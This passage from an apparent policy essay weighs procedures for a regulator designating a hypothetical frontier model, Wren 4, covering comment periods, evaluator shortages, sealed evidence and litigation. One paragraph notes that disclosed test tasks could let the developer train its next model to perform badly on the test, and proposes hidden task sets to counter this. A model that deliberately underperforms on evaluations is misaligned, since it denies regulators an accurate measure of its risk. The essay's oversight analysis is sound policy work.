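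These delays are a serious problem for general rules, but they do not apply to an individual decision about Wren 4. The authority can finish the slow rulemaking before any case begins. Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt AI rules from public comment. A fixed 30-day comment period seems better, because other developers may notice a flaw in a test before the authority uses that test against one of them.

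The authority can also start before a model is finished. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of large training runs in advance and, at a later stage, also submit a risk assessment before starting them. It notes that these runs are long, expensive and require extensive planning. Evaluators already working inside the company would save more time. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

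Finding enough evaluators may be harder than allowing enough time for the provider's answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that policymakers have not yet built most of what a testing regime needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. Skipping the hearing would shorten Harrow's case by about six weeks, but it would not make more qualified virologists available. It could also cause a longer delay later, as in *Hesai*, where the dispute over missing notice lasted almost two years.

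The objection holds for models that a company uses only internally. Harrow could use Wren 4 to help build Wren 5 during the 58 days, and a ban on publishing weights would not prevent that. If internal use is the danger, the authority needs either the emergency track or a general waiting period like the one Amodei proposes.

### Dangerous knowledge and endless lawsuits

Showing Harrow's experts the evidence would teach them little new about making weapons, because Harrow already has the model and can generate the same plans itself. The greater risk is that the evidence leaks or enters a public court file. Supervised reading rooms and sealed hearings reduce that risk, and the public needs only the results and the reasons.

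Disclosure could also help Harrow train Wren 5 to do badly on the test. The authority should therefore prepare two sets of tasks, use both, and show the experts one in full but only the scores and grading method for the other. It can then retire the disclosed set and compare the next model's results on the hidden one. If the case depends mainly on hidden tasks, the authority should give the result less weight, as *Kadi II* requires of evidence that the affected person could not answer.

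Rich companies may also sue over every designation, although of the four companies the Council designated, only MetLife sued. An AI provider may have more to gain from delay, but under this procedure the restrictions normally stay in force during the lawsuit and the court must rule within 60 days. Harrow also cannot save its best evidence for the judge, a tactic that failed for ByteDance.

A company can still overwhelm a small authority with documents, as MetLife's 21,000 pages suggest. The authority could adopt the EU's page limit for answers to a proposed fine and its rule that attachments be proportionate in number and length. The authority will also need enough money for its own lawyers and evaluators, or it may avoid the largest companies and designate only those that cannot afford to fight. Publishing its reasons for closing each case would make that pattern easier to see.
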